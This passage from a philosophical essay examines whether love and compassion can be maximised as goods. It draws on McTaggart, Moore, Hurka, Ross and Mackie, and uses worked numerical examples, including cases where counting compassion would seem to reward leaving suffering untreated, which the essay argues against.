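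Multiplying everything together as a compromise makes doubling the intensity exactly as good as doubling the years, and it leaves out who gets the love. If the visitors loved the pensioners back, someone who thinks the first person to love you matters more than the tenth would prefer the visiting service to the shared house by a wider margin.

### How love grows with the number of people

If everyone in a group of n people loves everyone else, each person loves n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) relationships. Ten people have 90 and twenty have 380, so doubling the group more than quadruples the number of relationships.

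Total happiness doesn't normally grow like this. Twenty people have twice the total happiness of ten people if everyone is equally happy. With love, the benefit of adding one person depends on how many are already there. Someone who joins a group of ten adds 20 relationships, because she loves all ten people and they all love her. If she joined a group of a thousand, she would add 2,000. This would affect any decision about creating people.

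People who want to maximise love would also have a reason to prefer large communities. Two separate villages of ten have 180 relationships in total, counting each direction separately, and merging them would raise the number to 380 without adding any people. In McTaggart's early picture of a perfect world, everyone is in the closest of relations with everyone else, so nothing stops the total from growing in this way.

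Real people have limited time and attention. Bieber remarks that we might doubt someone's love if they claimed too many close friends. If nobody can love more than five people, ten villagers have at most 50 relationships and twenty have at most 100. Love then grows in proportion to population, as happiness does, so merging the villages does not increase it.

With a fixed capacity, it also takes more people for faint love to exceed deep love in total. Ten people who all love one another with an intensity of 100 produce a total of 9,000. If everyone in a larger group loves everyone else with an intensity of 1, the group needs only 96 members to exceed this, since 96 × 95 is 9,120. If each member can love only nine others, the group needs 1,001.

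Even the summer concerts could become the best way to increase love. An audience of 4,000 contains 15,996,000 possible relationships. If each listener became fonder of every other by one hundred-thousandth of a unit, the concerts would add about 160 units of love. The reunion adds 100 if the father and daughter come to love each other with an intensity of 50. (These figures leave out duration and the love that the family already has.)

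The obvious reply is that people at a concert don't come to love the 3,999 strangers around them. McTaggart could add that general goodwill isn't love, because love involves feeling united with a particular person. That seems right, but anyone who counts love by pairs then has to be sure that the love each concertgoer feels for each stranger is exactly zero, not just tiny.

### Moore's more modest ranking

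G. E. Moore, a former student of McTaggart's, thought that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the greatest goods we know. He too wanted as much of them as possible, and held that duties are justified only for their sake. But he did not make love supreme in McTaggart's sense, since he did not claim that enough affection would outweigh any amount of beauty.

Moore also thought that the most valuable kind of affection includes appreciating another person's admirable qualities, so it matters whom one loves. McTaggart thought that we love the person and not the qualities. On McTaggart's view, a mother's devotion to a selfish, dishonest son could therefore be worth as much as her devotion to his generous sister. Moore would probably value her devotion to the son less.

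Because Moore judged such experiences as wholes, he had no simple way to add up their parts, and he would not have counted the warmth in the audience pair by pair. But he would have had a reason to pay for the concerts that McTaggart's argument for love doesn't provide, which is that 4,000 people might hear something beautiful. His comparison of the concerts with the reunion would have depended partly on what music the town planned to play.

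## Whether happiness can serve as the guide to love

Someone who wants more love in the world still has to decide what to do, and love is hard to measure. In his early work, McTaggart argued for deciding by happiness instead, in "The Supreme Good and the Moral Criterion", a chapter of his 1901 book. If he is right, a person could consider love the highest good and still make most of her choices as a classical utilitarian would.

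The chapter describes the supreme good as a harmony of persons, in which everyone's purpose fully expresses who they are and the whole universe fits that purpose. In *Mr. McTaggart's Ethics*, Moore (1903) identifies this harmony with the world of loving persons that McTaggart took to be the only reality. This state would be pleasant, but McTaggart considered the pleasure only one element of it.

### A stockbroker's opinion

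McTaggart thinks we can use happiness as a sign of the supreme good, much as an ordinary investor can use a good stockbroker's belief in a stock as a sign that it is safe. The belief doesn't make the stock safe, but the investor will usually do better by following the stockbroker than by trying to work out for himself what makes a stock safe. McTaggart's case is slightly stronger than this comparison suggests because, as Bieber points out, happiness is also part of what makes an outcome good. People who go by happiness therefore gain something even when it misleads them about the rest.

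McTaggart adds that the test needn't cover a good that "we may enjoy when we get it, but cannot get by our own action". Love partly fits this description, since he thought nobody can love by deciding to. But people can move closer to their friends or pay for a family's air fares, so the test still has to work for some choices that affect love.

He makes three claims:

1. We can't tell from the idea of perfection which action to choose.
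2. We can get a definite answer by adding up pleasures and pains, whether or not the answer is correct.
3. Someone who thinks perfection is the supreme good can still use this answer, and will make fewer mistakes with it than with any other test.

### Perfect harmony and the case of marriage

An action might be good because it makes the near future more like the supreme good, or because it helps to bring about the supreme good in the end. McTaggart thinks we know far too little to judge which actions help to bring it about in the end. We therefore have to ask which action would make the near future most like the supreme good, and he argues that we can seldom judge this either.

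McTaggart's main example is a proposal to replace marriage with unions that the partners could end whenever they wished. Supporters of marriage can say that all relationships are permanent in a perfect world. Their opponents can say that in a perfect world every relationship freely expresses people's feelings, so a couple should part when their feelings change. Both are right about the perfect world, but this is little help in our world, because a perfect world has no sex or children, which he notes matter a good deal to marriage. To choose between the two systems, we would need to know whether constancy with some constraint is closer to perfection than freedom with some caprice. He suspects that most people support marriage because they have estimated how much happiness we would lose by abolishing it.

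He also warns that the ideal is too easy to use in arguments. An opponent of marriage can call freedom the "higher" order, and a supporter can call order the "higher" freedom. A couple thinking of separating could argue about "true love" in the same way, one claiming that it stays and the other that it lets go.

Dividing money raises the same problem. A man with a thousand pounds a year can send his sons to a first-rate school and let his old nurse go to the workhouse, or choose a second-rate school and pay her a pension. He may love them all. Imagining a perfect world doesn't help him divide his income, because a perfect world has no school bills or workhouses.

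This is a good objection to using perfect love as a guide, but it is much weaker against someone who wants more love between imperfect people. The charity choosing between a dating agency and a shared house had to estimate how much people would love each other and for how long, but it didn't have to compare either scheme with perfect love. Bieber similarly says of perfection in general that we could use the ideal only to decide which human capacities are worth developing, then estimate how far each option develops them and add up the results. He cites Moore for this objection, along with the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who replied to McTaggart in two articles in *Mind* in 1903. The objection seems right, and it means that McTaggart needs a further reason to prefer happiness to love as a guide.

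### How well we can compare pleasures

One possible reason is that pleasures are easier to compare. McTaggart is sure he gets more than twice as much pleasure from a plate of turtle soup as from one of pea soup. He admits that nobody could say one pleasure was 3.77 times as great as another, but thinks rough estimates are useful. For example, if everyone who expected to enjoy Epping Forest more than Hampstead Heath went to Hampstead on the next bank holiday, people would surely enjoy themselves less.

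He also argues that uncertainty about enjoyment is less dangerous than uncertainty about perfection. If a diner can't tell whether she would enjoy turtle or asparagus more, the difference is probably small, so she will lose little by choosing wrongly. If we can't tell which system of marriage is closer to perfection, the difference could still be enormous.

The argument works for dinner, but some choices about happiness are more like the choice about marriage. A woman may be unsure whether she would be happier abroad because she can't foresee whom she would meet there, yet one choice could make her far happier than the other. Moore complains that all McTaggart's examples of successfully comparing pleasures are trivial. McTaggart writes only that we "may perhaps find excellent reasons" for keeping marriage, and doesn't give them. Moore doubts that an impartial count of pleasures has ever by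 itself convinced anyone about an important question.

Bieber can't see how to work out whether attending his own graduation or a friend's wedding would produce more pleasure overall, since each would please many people for different reasons. People can also make rough comparisons of love, and most can say with confidence that they love their sister more than their dentist. So happiness may be somewhat easier to estimate than love, but the difference is smaller than the soup example suggests.

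### When happiness and the supreme good come apart

McTaggart's third claim is that happiness is a fairly reliable sign of the supreme good, which he thinks consists of having fully developed ideals and having them satisfied. A person's ideals here include her tastes and what she cares about. Happiness measures how well her ideals are satisfied, because people are generally happier when the world is closer to what they want.

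Pursuing happiness often improves people's ideals as well. A man who wants to enjoy music more may study it and develop better taste. Someone who acts for other people's happiness often comes to care about it more. A student who visits a lonely neighbour just to cheer him up may grow fond of him.

But people can also be happy with poor ideals. Bieber imagines someone who believes he is capable only of following orders. He feels satisfied whenever he obeys, although he could get richer satisfaction from making his own plans. Similarly, in some marriages the wife thinks her only role is to please her husband. She may be content as long as he is pleased, but this doesn't show that he loves her.

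McTaggart gives several counter-examples of his own. A man who comes to love the truth more may have to give up comforting beliefs for depressing ones. A man in severe, constant pain might be less unhappy if he were always drugged with opiates, and his friends might be happier too, but he would lose the use of his mind.

The most important example for love is sympathy, which McTaggart thinks often brings the sympathiser more misery than happiness. Sympathy may also make him more useful, but if he has few chances to help, he may lose much more happiness than he gives.

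A lighthouse keeper, for example, might come to care about the crews of the ships he sees. He already keeps the lamp in perfect order, so he can do little more for them. If worrying about them lowers his happiness by 10 units a year and his occasional extra help raises theirs by 2, total happiness falls by 8. A classical utilitarian would have a reason to wish he had stayed indifferent. Someone who thinks goodwill is valuable in itself would count his concern for the crews as a gain, despite the loss of happiness.

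If compassion training does reduce distress, the keeper might be able to care about the crews without being so miserable. McTaggart's example would then apply mainly to people who share others' pain, and happiness would be a better guide to goodwill than he feared.

### The four cases

McTaggart sorts choices by how the happier option affects people's ideals. The table gives his advice, with examples about a retired grandfather who is thinking of moving house. In the examples, love replaces ideals.

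| Case | Effect of the happier option on ideals | McTaggart's advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | Choose the happier option | He would be happier near his daughter, and they would become closer |
| Second | None that anyone can see | Choose the happier option | Two flats in his daughter's street differ only in how sunny they are |
| Third | Perhaps large, but nobody knows whether good or bad | Choose the happier option | In a livelier town he might make close friends or lose touch with old ones |
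| Fourth | Bad | No reasonable solution | A villa in Spain would make him happier but distance him from his grandchildren |

In the fourth case, the villa increases total happiness even after we count the grandchildren's disappointment. McTaggart has no answer because he knows of no common measure for the gain in happiness and the loss in development. He thinks that one option really is better but that we can't find out which.

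Most people are less sceptical. McTaggart says they would approve of a man taking a drug that slightly clouds his mind to escape extreme pain, but not to avoid mild discomfort. They let a large gain in one good outweigh a moderate loss in another. McTaggart objects that we can't know how much happiness is worth a given amount of development. Yet he also thinks it is clear that we shouldn't always improve someone's ideals slightly when this would cause him great suffering. It is hard to see how he could know this without being able to compare happiness and development at least roughly.

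He later changed his mind. According to Bieber, a note in the second edition (1918) gives more weight to our immediate judgements about the relative value of unlike goods. With that change, the grandfather can reasonably decide that a little more sunshine isn't worth losing touch with his grandchildren.

In 1901, McTaggart thought cases of the fourth kind would be fairly uncommon, partly because we often can't control how people's ideals develop. For example, a boy's teachers can't stop him from eventually preferring claret to sweets, however hard they try. McTaggart also took comfort in his belief that the supreme good was the ultimate nature of reality and so would arrive in the end whatever anyone did.

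People who don't share this belief have more reason to worry about the fourth case, and it doesn't seem rare with love. Anyone who takes a pleasant job that leaves less time for an old friend may face it, if other people's gains make up for the friend's loss.

### Moore's objections

Moore objected to McTaggart's reasons for calling the harmony of persons supremely good, and to using pleasure to decide what to do. He agreed that we should bring about as much good as possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) says that his version of this idea echoed McTaggart's.

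McTaggart calls the harmony supremely good because everyone in it would be completely and permanently satisfied. Moore replies that, on this principle, any universe that completely satisfied everyone would be perfectly good, no matter what satisfied them. So if love is the supreme good only because it satisfies people, a world of equally satisfied people who loved nobody would be just as good.

Moore's main practical objection is to the third case, where we can't tell which option is better in other respects. He thinks the options are extremely unlikely to be exactly equal. If they are unequal, he says, we are just as likely to be right by choosing the less pleasant one.

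That is not always so. Suppose moving to the livelier town gives the grandfather extra happiness worth 10 units of value, and the effect on his friendships is equally likely to be worth anything from −100 to +100. The move is then a mistake only if his friendships lose more than 10 units, so it has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and on average it leaves things 10 units better. When gains and losses to his friendships are equally likely, as they are here, McTaggart is right to let happiness decide.

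Moore has a better version of the objection. If two options are too hard to compare, adding a little pleasure to one usually won't make them comparable. His example is McTaggart's question of whether public schools are good for boys. Such a school makes a boy more genuine, while education at home makes him more cultured. A parent who can't rank the two on everything else could choose the school for genuineness, but could equally choose home for culture. Choosing by pleasure would be no better justified than either.

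So the third case depends on what kind of ignorance we are in. If the grandfather has reason to think that the effects on his friendships are as likely to be good as bad, he can use happiness as his guide. If he has no idea of the odds, he is as clueless about those effects as some people think we are about the distant future, and he can't assume that they cancel out. But he probably has some evidence about them, such as knowing which of his friends would take a train to see him.

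Bieber reconstructs McTaggart's reasoning about the third case as a kind of wager. If we choose the happier option, we can expect to do as well as possible in happiness and may do so in development too. If we choose the other, we may do as well as possible in development but not in happiness. But this reasoning depends only on how many goods we secure, not on how much of each is at stake. A grandfather who gains 1 unit of happiness and loses 80 units of friendship has secured one of the two goods but made a bad choice.

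In the fourth case, Moore thinks we can sometimes see that the less pleasant option is better. He compares someone who feels love and great pleasure with a drunkard who gets twice as much pleasure from breaking crockery, and thinks the first state of mind is far more than twice as good. He also thinks a lifetime of genuineness is certainly worth more than a moment's enjoyment of turtle soup. These extreme comparisons are convincing, but the grandfather can't use them to work out how many sunny afternoons are worth a weekly visit from his grandchildren, and Moore admits that they can't settle practical cases by themselves.

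He also notices a case McTaggart left out, in which two options are equally pleasant but one brings more of some other good. If two flats were equally pleasant for everyone, anyone who values love would choose the one nearer their grandchildren. This is a small correction, but it means pleasure can't be the only guide.

Moore goes further and argues that pleasure has very little value on its own, though it can add a lot to the value of something else, such as loving a person. He concludes that almost any greater good would be a better guide. On this view, if the grandfather chooses by love and is mistaken, he still has his grandchildren nearby, which is worth more than the sunshine he would have if he mistakenly chose by pleasure. This argument will persuade people who already think love is worth much more than pleasure, but it doesn't cover pain. The hospice patients' agony is still an important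 consideration, even for someone who thinks the concerts would add little of value.

### When happiness is a fair sign of love

Happiness is a good proxy for love only if the two rise and fall together in the choices people face. Finding that people with close relationships are happier on average doesn't show this, because cheerful people may find it easier to make friends, and good health may help people to be both happy and sociable. Better evidence would come from following the same people as they gain or lose a relationship, and comparing them with similar people whose relationships don't change.

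Even proof that love makes people happy would not make happiness a reliable guide to love, because many other things make people happy too. A pay rise might make everyone in an office happier without bringing any of them closer. A government that used happiness as a proxy for love could raise everyone's pay and wrongly conclude that people loved one another more.

Happiness is most useful as a guide to love when the options are all about how people get on with each other. If two sisters enjoy their weekly walks and dread their phone calls, they will probably become closer by walking more and phoning less. Long-lasting misery between two people also gives them a good reason to find out what is wrong, though it doesn't prove that they have stopped loving each other.

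The answer can also depend on which kind of happiness we mean. A mother who gets up three times a night with a new baby may feel exhausted and irritable for most of the day, yet say that her life as a whole is going very well. Her daily feelings are a useful guide to whether she needs help, but not to how much she loves the baby.

The same is true of a man who looks after his wife when she has dementia. He may be tired and lonely because he loves her too much to leave her with anyone else. If a nurse came twice a week, he would be happier and might also be more patient with his wife, so happiness and love would both be reasons to pay for the nurse. But he might be happier still if he stopped caring what happened to his wife. A friend who judged only by the man's own happiness would have to welcome that change, although a classical utilitarian would also count its effect on her.

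Grief can reverse the relationship between love and happiness. In the month after a funeral, a widow who loved her husband will usually be much unhappier than one who was indifferent to hers. Anyone who judged the two marriages by the widows' happiness that month would wrongly conclude that the indifferent widow had loved her husband more.

Looking at a longer period often corrects this. If the loving wife gained 20 units of happiness a year for forty years and then lost 100 a year for two years, she is 600 units ahead, while an indifferent wife who gained 5 units a year and felt no grief is only 200 ahead. Counting everyone's happiness can also correct it. A hospice volunteer who befriends a dying man may lose more happiness through grief than she gained from his company, but the friendship may have made his last weeks much happier.

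VanderWeele describes a prisoner whose love can do nothing for his dying wife. If he could bring himself to forget her, he would be happier and she would be no worse off. A guide based on happiness therefore favours forgetting her, even when corrected to cover a longer period or count more people.

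## Compassion as an amount to be increased

People can love one another more without anyone being hurt. Compassion is harder to increase because it is a response to suffering. If hospice patients receive morphine, for example, their nurses have less pain to respond to. Someone who wanted only to maximise compassion would have a reason to leave the patients in pain and invite more visitors to feel compassion for them.

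Hardly anyone wants to maximise compassion alone. But many people think compassion is good in itself, not only for the help it leads to, and want to count it alongside happiness and suffering. They too have to explain why they wouldn't sometimes prefer more suffering if it led to more compassion.

### Moore on real and imagined suffering

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore says he thinks compassion is admirable in itself and that its proper object is pain. The object matters because nobody would find a man's pity admirable if he felt it because somebody else was happily admiring something that deserved it. Compassion therefore owes part of its value to the thought of something bad, and people who never had such thoughts would miss out on some admirable states of mind.

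Compassion doesn't require anyone to suffer, since a theatre audience can pity King Lear, whose sufferings are imaginary. Moore is sure that appreciating a tragedy is a great good. He is almost as sure that if Lear's sufferings were real, any extra value in the audience's pity would not outweigh them.

*The Ideal* does give real suffering a small advantage as an object of compassion. Moore thinks compassion for a real person is better "as a whole" than compassion for a fictional one, though the situation may still be bad "on the whole". The value of something as a whole is what the combination of its parts contributes, and its value on the whole also includes the parts themselves. Suppose that pity for Lear is worth 1, that pity for a real old man whose daughters have thrown him out is worth 1.5, and that the old man's pain is worth −10. The pity is better in the second case, but the total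 is −8.5. (Moore also thinks it is worse to pity someone we wrongly believe to be suffering than to pity a character we know is invented.)

Moore concludes that it is not good for suffering to exist so that we can feel compassion for it. His ideal world would contain tragedies but no real pain. In our world, though, he thinks *The Ideal* gives us a reason to feel compassion even when we can't help. If nobody can relieve the old man's pain, a total of −8.5 with compassion is better than −10 without it. Kant thought that sharing the pain of a friend we can't help only adds a second sufferer. Moore would count the compassion as a gain, to weigh against any pain it causes. He adds that we often have to give up this gain for a greater one, so a nurse should fetch a patient's morphine rather than sit pitying him.

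Moore's position is attractive, but he gives little support for its most important claim, that real suffering is always bad enough to make the total negative. He says only that he sees no reason to think otherwise. Thomas Hurka offers a more general principle.

### Why compassion is worth less than the pain

Hurka's theory starts with some basic goods and evils and then gives rules for valuing people's attitudes to them. The theory is recursive, which means that the rules also apply to attitudes towards other attitudes. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, sets out a simplified version with six clauses:

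- Pleasure is good.
- Pain is evil.
- Loving good: pleasure about something good is good.
- Loving evil: pleasure about something evil is evil.
- Hating good: pain about something good is evil.
- Hating evil: pain about something evil is good.

Compassion comes under the last clause. The full theory also covers desires, and *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) describes a compassionate person as wanting someone's pain to end and being pained when it doesn't. Ideally, her attitudes are in proportion to what they are about, so if one patient's pain is five times as intense as another's, she should be five times as pained by it.

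Suppose a daughter is pained by her father's pain. Hurka thinks her pain is evil because all pain is evil, but also good because it is pain at something evil. He points out that we sometimes hide bad news from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. If sympathetic pain were purely good, we would have a reason to tell our friends about all our pains.

Hiller finds it odd to call the same state both good and evil. He suggests we could drop the two clauses about hating, so that the daughter's pain is simply bad. We may think it good only because people who feel such pain usually also wish the sufferer well or try to help. This would simplify the theory but not remove the difficulty, because Hiller still counts wishing someone well as good, and the daughter can't wish for her father's pain to end unless she thinks he is in pain.

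Hurka argues that a virtuous attitude always has less value than its object. On his view, compassion for a pain can't be as good as the pain is bad, because it can't be better to have "pain and a feeling of compassion for it than no pain and no compassion". Virtue can still be worth more than a smaller pleasure. If an attitude can be worth up to half as much as its object, then pursuing 10 units of pleasure for somebody else can be worth 5, which is more than 1 unit of pleasure for oneself.

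*Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* (2009) suggests a possible exception when someone has a very intense and inappropriate attitude to something minor. If a man spends a whole afternoon gloating because his neighbour stubbed her toe, his gloating may be worse than her injury. But this exception is about vice, so it gives nobody a reason to want more minor injuries.

### When a crowd is watching

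The principle works well when one person feels compassion for one pain. Suppose the pain is worth −10 and each onlooker's compassion is worth +1, after subtracting any pain it causes the onlooker.

| Onlookers | Value of the pain | Value of their compassion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | −10 | +1 | −9 |
| 10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 11 | −10 | +11 | +1 |

Each onlooker's compassion satisfies Hurka's principle, because its goodness is 1 and the badness of the pain is 10. But if we add up the compassion of all eleven onlookers, the total is 11, which outweighs the pain and makes the situation better than if nobody had suffered.

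Hurka's *Value Theory* compares a pain with a single feeling of compassion and doesn't discuss what happens when many people feel compassion for the same pain. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, seem to notice this gap when they summarise his theory. They write that virtuous attitudes are worth less than the basic goods, then add the more cautious claim that "at least the value of my virtuous loving of a good" is less than the value of that good. The cautious claim leaves open how much everyone's attitudes are worth together.

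The problem gets worse if the value of compassion is in proportion to the pain. Suppose each onlooker's compassion is worth a tenth as much as the pain is bad. If the pain has a badness of p and there are n onlookers, the total value is:

p × (n/10 − 1)

If each onlooker's compassion is worth a tenth as much as the pain is bad, then with eleven onlookers a pain of 10 gives a total of +1 and a pain of 100 gives +10. With more than ten onlookers, worse pain gives a better total. If each onlooker's compassion is worth half as much as the pain is bad, three onlookers are enough for this to happen.

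The crowd could also be watching on television. Suppose 100,000 people see a report about the hospice, and each viewer's compassion is worth only 0.001 units. Their compassion totals 100 units, while the morphine would relieve 60 units of suffering. If treating the patients first would stop viewers from feeling sorry for them, someone who added up these values would want to delay the morphine until after the broadcast.

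Hurka's clauses can produce a similar result without a crowd. Suppose every attitude is worth 60 per cent as much as its object. A patient's pain is worth −10 and his nurse's compassion is worth +6. A colleague is glad of her compassion, which is worth +3.6, and a trainee is glad that the colleague appreciates it, which is worth +2.16. The three attitudes add up to 11.76, which outweighs the pain. If an attitude could be worth at most half as much as its object, the values would be at most 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their sum would never exceed 10. But a crowd could still outweigh the pain under that limit.

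One solution is to let each extra onlooker add less than the one before. If the first adds 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total stays below 2 however many people watch. Another is to take the average value of the onlookers' compassion. A footnote in *Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* expresses doubts about both as general alternatives to adding up value. With diminishing value, a later arrival adds less than an identical earlier one, so the eleventh nurse's compassion would be worth almost nothing just because ten others arrived first. With averages, we have to decide what to average over. A visitor who felt only mildly sorry for the patient would also make things worse by lowering the average, which seems unfair to her.

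It seems best to accept something like the first solution and hold that the total value of all the compassion for a pain is less than the badness of the pain. This treats the eleventh nurse oddly, but that is easier to accept than the claim that she makes the patient's agony a good thing. With this limit, the value of people's compassion could never justify causing pain or leaving it untreated. Their compassion would matter mainly when nobody could relieve the pain.

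Aristotelians can avoid this problem differently. They think the value of virtue is different from the value consequentialists give to states of affairs, and in some sense greater. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends this view against Hurka. If the Aristotelians are right, we can't just weigh eleven people's compassion against a pain in the same sum. But then it is also unclear what maximising compassion would mean.

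### Ross and the price of pain

The philosopher W. D. Ross ranked virtue much higher than Hurka does. He thought an act was virtuous if the agent did it out of a desire to do her duty, to bring about something good, or to give another being pleasure or prevent its pain. Acting out of compassion is therefore virtuous. Skelton (2024) explains in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Ross believed no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue, and takes him to hold the same about avoiding pain. In that case, one onlooker's virtuous response could outweigh a pain of 10 or 10 million, so we don't need eleven onlookers.

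One of Ross's two arguments is that we often feel a duty to become morally better but seldom, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Skelton replies that even if this is true, it doesn't show that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. The argument is also weak when applied to pain, because someone who lets herself suffer seriously when she could easily prevent it does seem to be doing something wrong.

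Ross's other argument is that if we could weigh pleasure against virtue, a torturer's pleasure would be good overall as long as it was intense enough. Skelton borrows Hurka's reply that each increase in a pleasure's intensity may add less value than the last, and that the total may have a fairly low limit. The torturer's pleasure could then never outweigh his cruelty and his victim's pain, even though virtue is only finitely better than pleasure. This is much like McTaggart's suggestion about love, and it puts no limit on how bad pain can be. Moore similarly thought that pain is a far greater evil than pleasure is a good. So even if virtue outweighed any amount of pleasure, it might not outweigh severe pain.

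The ranking is very hard to accept in particular cases. Skelton imagines that you need some surplus medicine to prevent a serious illness, and could get it by telling a lie that would make your character very slightly worse. Most people would think it reasonable to lie. Hurka objects that if virtue has infinite value, a virtuous person in constant agony has an overwhelmingly good life, which would be worse if he were slightly less virtuous but ecstatically happy.

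Or suppose a doctor can cure a man's chronic pain, but the nephew who has been kindly looking after him would then return to his own affairs and become a slightly less caring person. If virtue always comes first, the doctor has a reason not to cure the man. Ross recognises a separate duty not to harm people, which he considers more stringent than the duty to do good, so he could say that nobody may harm the man to improve his nephew. But the doctor would not be harming anyone by leaving the man uncured. Curing him falls under the duty to do good, and on Skelton's reading, Ross puts virtue ahead of relieving pain within that duty.

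### Does compassion justify a world with suffering?

Some theologians have argued that God allows suffering partly because it makes sympathy and courage possible. J. L. Mackie criticised this defence in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955). He called pain and misery first-order evils, and sympathy and heroism second-order goods because they depend on those evils.

Mackie objects that suffering also makes second-order evils possible, such as cruelty and callousness. In the earlier sum, if ten of the eleven onlookers feel compassion and the eleventh enjoys the sight, which counts as −3, the total falls from +1 to −3. Anyone who wants suffering for the sake of people's responses to it has to count the bad ones too.

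He also objects that a God who cared about promoting sympathy and not about minimising pain would not be sympathetic himself. Similarly, a doctor who withheld morphine so that more visitors would pity his patients might increase the total amount of compassion, but he would show none himself. A compassionate person would give the patients the morphine, so the guide reading and the quantity reading of "maximise compassion" recommend opposite actions here.

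John Hick replies to objections of this kind in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thinks the critics imagine God as a pet owner who ought to make the cage as comfortable as possible. He instead compares God to parents who want their children to become good people and not only to enjoy themselves. He argues that people would have no chance to develop compassion in a world where nobody could be harmed. He also argues that suffering has to be somewhat haphazard, because we would feel little compassion for people if they only ever suffered what they deserved or what was good for them.

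Parents sometimes let a child face a disappointment to build her character. But they don't break a neighbour's leg so that she can learn to be kind to him, and Hick's argument doesn't suggest that they should. He is trying to explain why a creator might make a world with suffering in it, and people in such a world already have plenty of suffering to respond to. Moore is less sympathetic to arguments like Hick's. In *The Ideal*, he accepts that an evil could in principle be a necessary part of the greatest good, but he sees no reason to believe this of any actual evil, however small.

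### Other ways to count compassion

Someone who still wants to increase compassion could try to count it in a way that doesn't reward suffering. Suppose a town council can afford only one of four projects. The local hospital has ten patients in equal pain. Six each have a relative who feels compassion for them, and nobody feels compassion for the other four.

- Painkillers would end the pain of all ten patients.
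- A film about the ward would make 1,000 viewers feel compassion for all ten patients, but would not change their treatment.
- A course would make fifty teenagers more compassionate for life, though at present they don't know anyone in pain.
- Free performances of *King Lear* would lead 3,000 people to pity Lear.

The best project depends on what the council counts:

| What the council wants to increase | Best project |
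|---|---|
| Feelings of compassion for people who are really suffering | Film |
| Lasting dispositions to be compassionate | Course |
| Compassionate wishes that come true | Painkillers |
| The share of suffering for which someone feels compassion | Film, or a tie between film and painkillers |
| Feelings of compassion for real or imagined suffering | *King Lear* |

A person can have a compassionate disposition even when nobody is suffering. Hurka (2006) reports in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* that Ross thought a habitually unselfish person's state of mind was better than a habitually selfish person's, even when neither was exercising the habit. So a council that counts compassionate dispositions can keep its total high without any patients being in pain.

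But it has no reason to buy the painkillers either. It would also ignore much that seems valuable. Hurka thinks most of the value of virtue lies in particular acts, desires and feelings, whether or not they are typical of the person. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, the army doesn't check whether he was usually brave before awarding him a medal. If a normally selfish man sits up all night with a dying stranger out of real concern for her, his concern is as admirable as a kinder man's would be.

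Counting dispositions could bring back the reason to want suffering. If teenagers become compassionate mainly by going through hard times, the council might prefer them to have some, unless meditation or novels worked equally well. Some psychologists doubt that most people have stable character traits, and think that small features of a situation explain much of what people do. If they are right, the course may achieve little, and the council would do better to follow Hurka's suggestion of putting people in situations that encourage generosity.

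Moore's remarks about tragedy suggest that compassion for imagined suffering should count too. Even if compassion for a real patient is worth 1.5 times as much as pity for Lear, the film scores 1,500 and the play 3,000. But if the play attracted only 1,000 people, it would score 1,000. The film would then score higher, and the council would again want the ward to stay as it is. Stories remove the reason to want real suffering only if they can produce at least as much compassion as the real suffering does.

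*Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* reports Stephen Kershnar's argument that this way of counting doesn't fit the recursive structure of Hurka's theory. In that theory compassion is good because its object is evil, but Lear's pain doesn't exist, so it has no value for an attitude to match. Hurka could answer as Moore does, that the audience's pity is appropriate because Lear's pain *would be* a great evil if it existed. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't make pity for Lear a good goal for the council. William James described a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman is freezing to death outside, and her pity for the characters would add to the council's total.

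If the council counts wishes that come true, the result is more appealing: it buys the painkillers and fulfils the six relatives' wishes. But if it had only enough for six patients, it would treat the ones with relatives and leave the four lonely ones in pain. A vaccine that prevented the illness would add nothing to the count, since nobody would have wished for the pain to end. The council could also raise the count from six to 1,006 by showing the film before giving out the painkillers. It could even raise it by hurting people in public and then stopping, because that would fulfil the onlookers' wishes for the pain to end.

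Hurka raises a similar problem for the theory that it is good to have a desire and satisfy it. If that were true, people should form strong desires that are certain to be satisfied, such as a desire for grass to be green. He says most desire theorists think instead that the thing desired is good. Applied to compassion, this means the patients' freedom from pain is good, and the council gains nothing by creating more wishes for it. An impartially compassionate person would also wish for the four lonely patients to be free of pain, and for the vaccine to work. If the council tries to bring about what she wishes for, it is trying to reduce suffering. It might still reject negative utilitarianism because of how that theory adds up different people's pain, but it is no longer trying to increase compassion.

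The remaining option is to count the share of suffering for which someone feels compassion. This is now six out of ten, or 60 per cent, and the film would raise it to 100 per cent. The painkillers would leave no suffering, so the council would have to decide whether to count that as 100 per cent. Even if it did, the share would be a poor guide. It would fall to zero if the council treated only the six patients with relatives, and it would rise to 92 per cent (46 out of 50) if forty more people were put in the same pain, each with a devoted visitor.

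The council could avoid these results by minimising the *amount* of suffering for which nobody feels compassion. Adding forty patients with devoted visitors would then achieve nothing. A possible reason for counting this way comes from a review of Hurka's book *The Best Things in Life*, which says that a lack of benevolence is a defect because people ought to feel benevolent in some situations. If so, it is bad when nobody cares about the four lonely patients, but we don't have to create more patients for people to care about.

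This gives the council no reason to cause suffering, but it doesn't give enough reason to relieve it. The council could find visitors for the four lonely patients instead of treating them, and it would have no reason to treat the other six. *Suffering and the Primacy of Virtue* uses William Rowe's example of a fawn that is still alive after being horribly burned in a forest fire. Suppose a ranger is the first to find it. If she only wanted to reduce the amount of suffering that nobody cares about, she could do so either by putting the fawn out of its pain or by standing beside it and feeling sorry. To explain why she shouldn't just stand there, we have to say that the fawn's pain is bad in itself.

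## Whether one can love people while trying to maximise love

The ranger who only stands beside the fawn cares more about there being compassion than about the fawn. Someone who wants as much love in the world as possible can make a similar mistake by caring more about how much love there is than about her friends.

Suppose Clara has promised to keep an embarrassing secret for her old friend Ruth. If Clara tells it at a dinner, four lonely newcomers will laugh, relax and form two lasting friendships, but Ruth will hear about it and never speak to Clara again. Telling the secret would create two friendships and end one, so by a simple count Clara should tell it.

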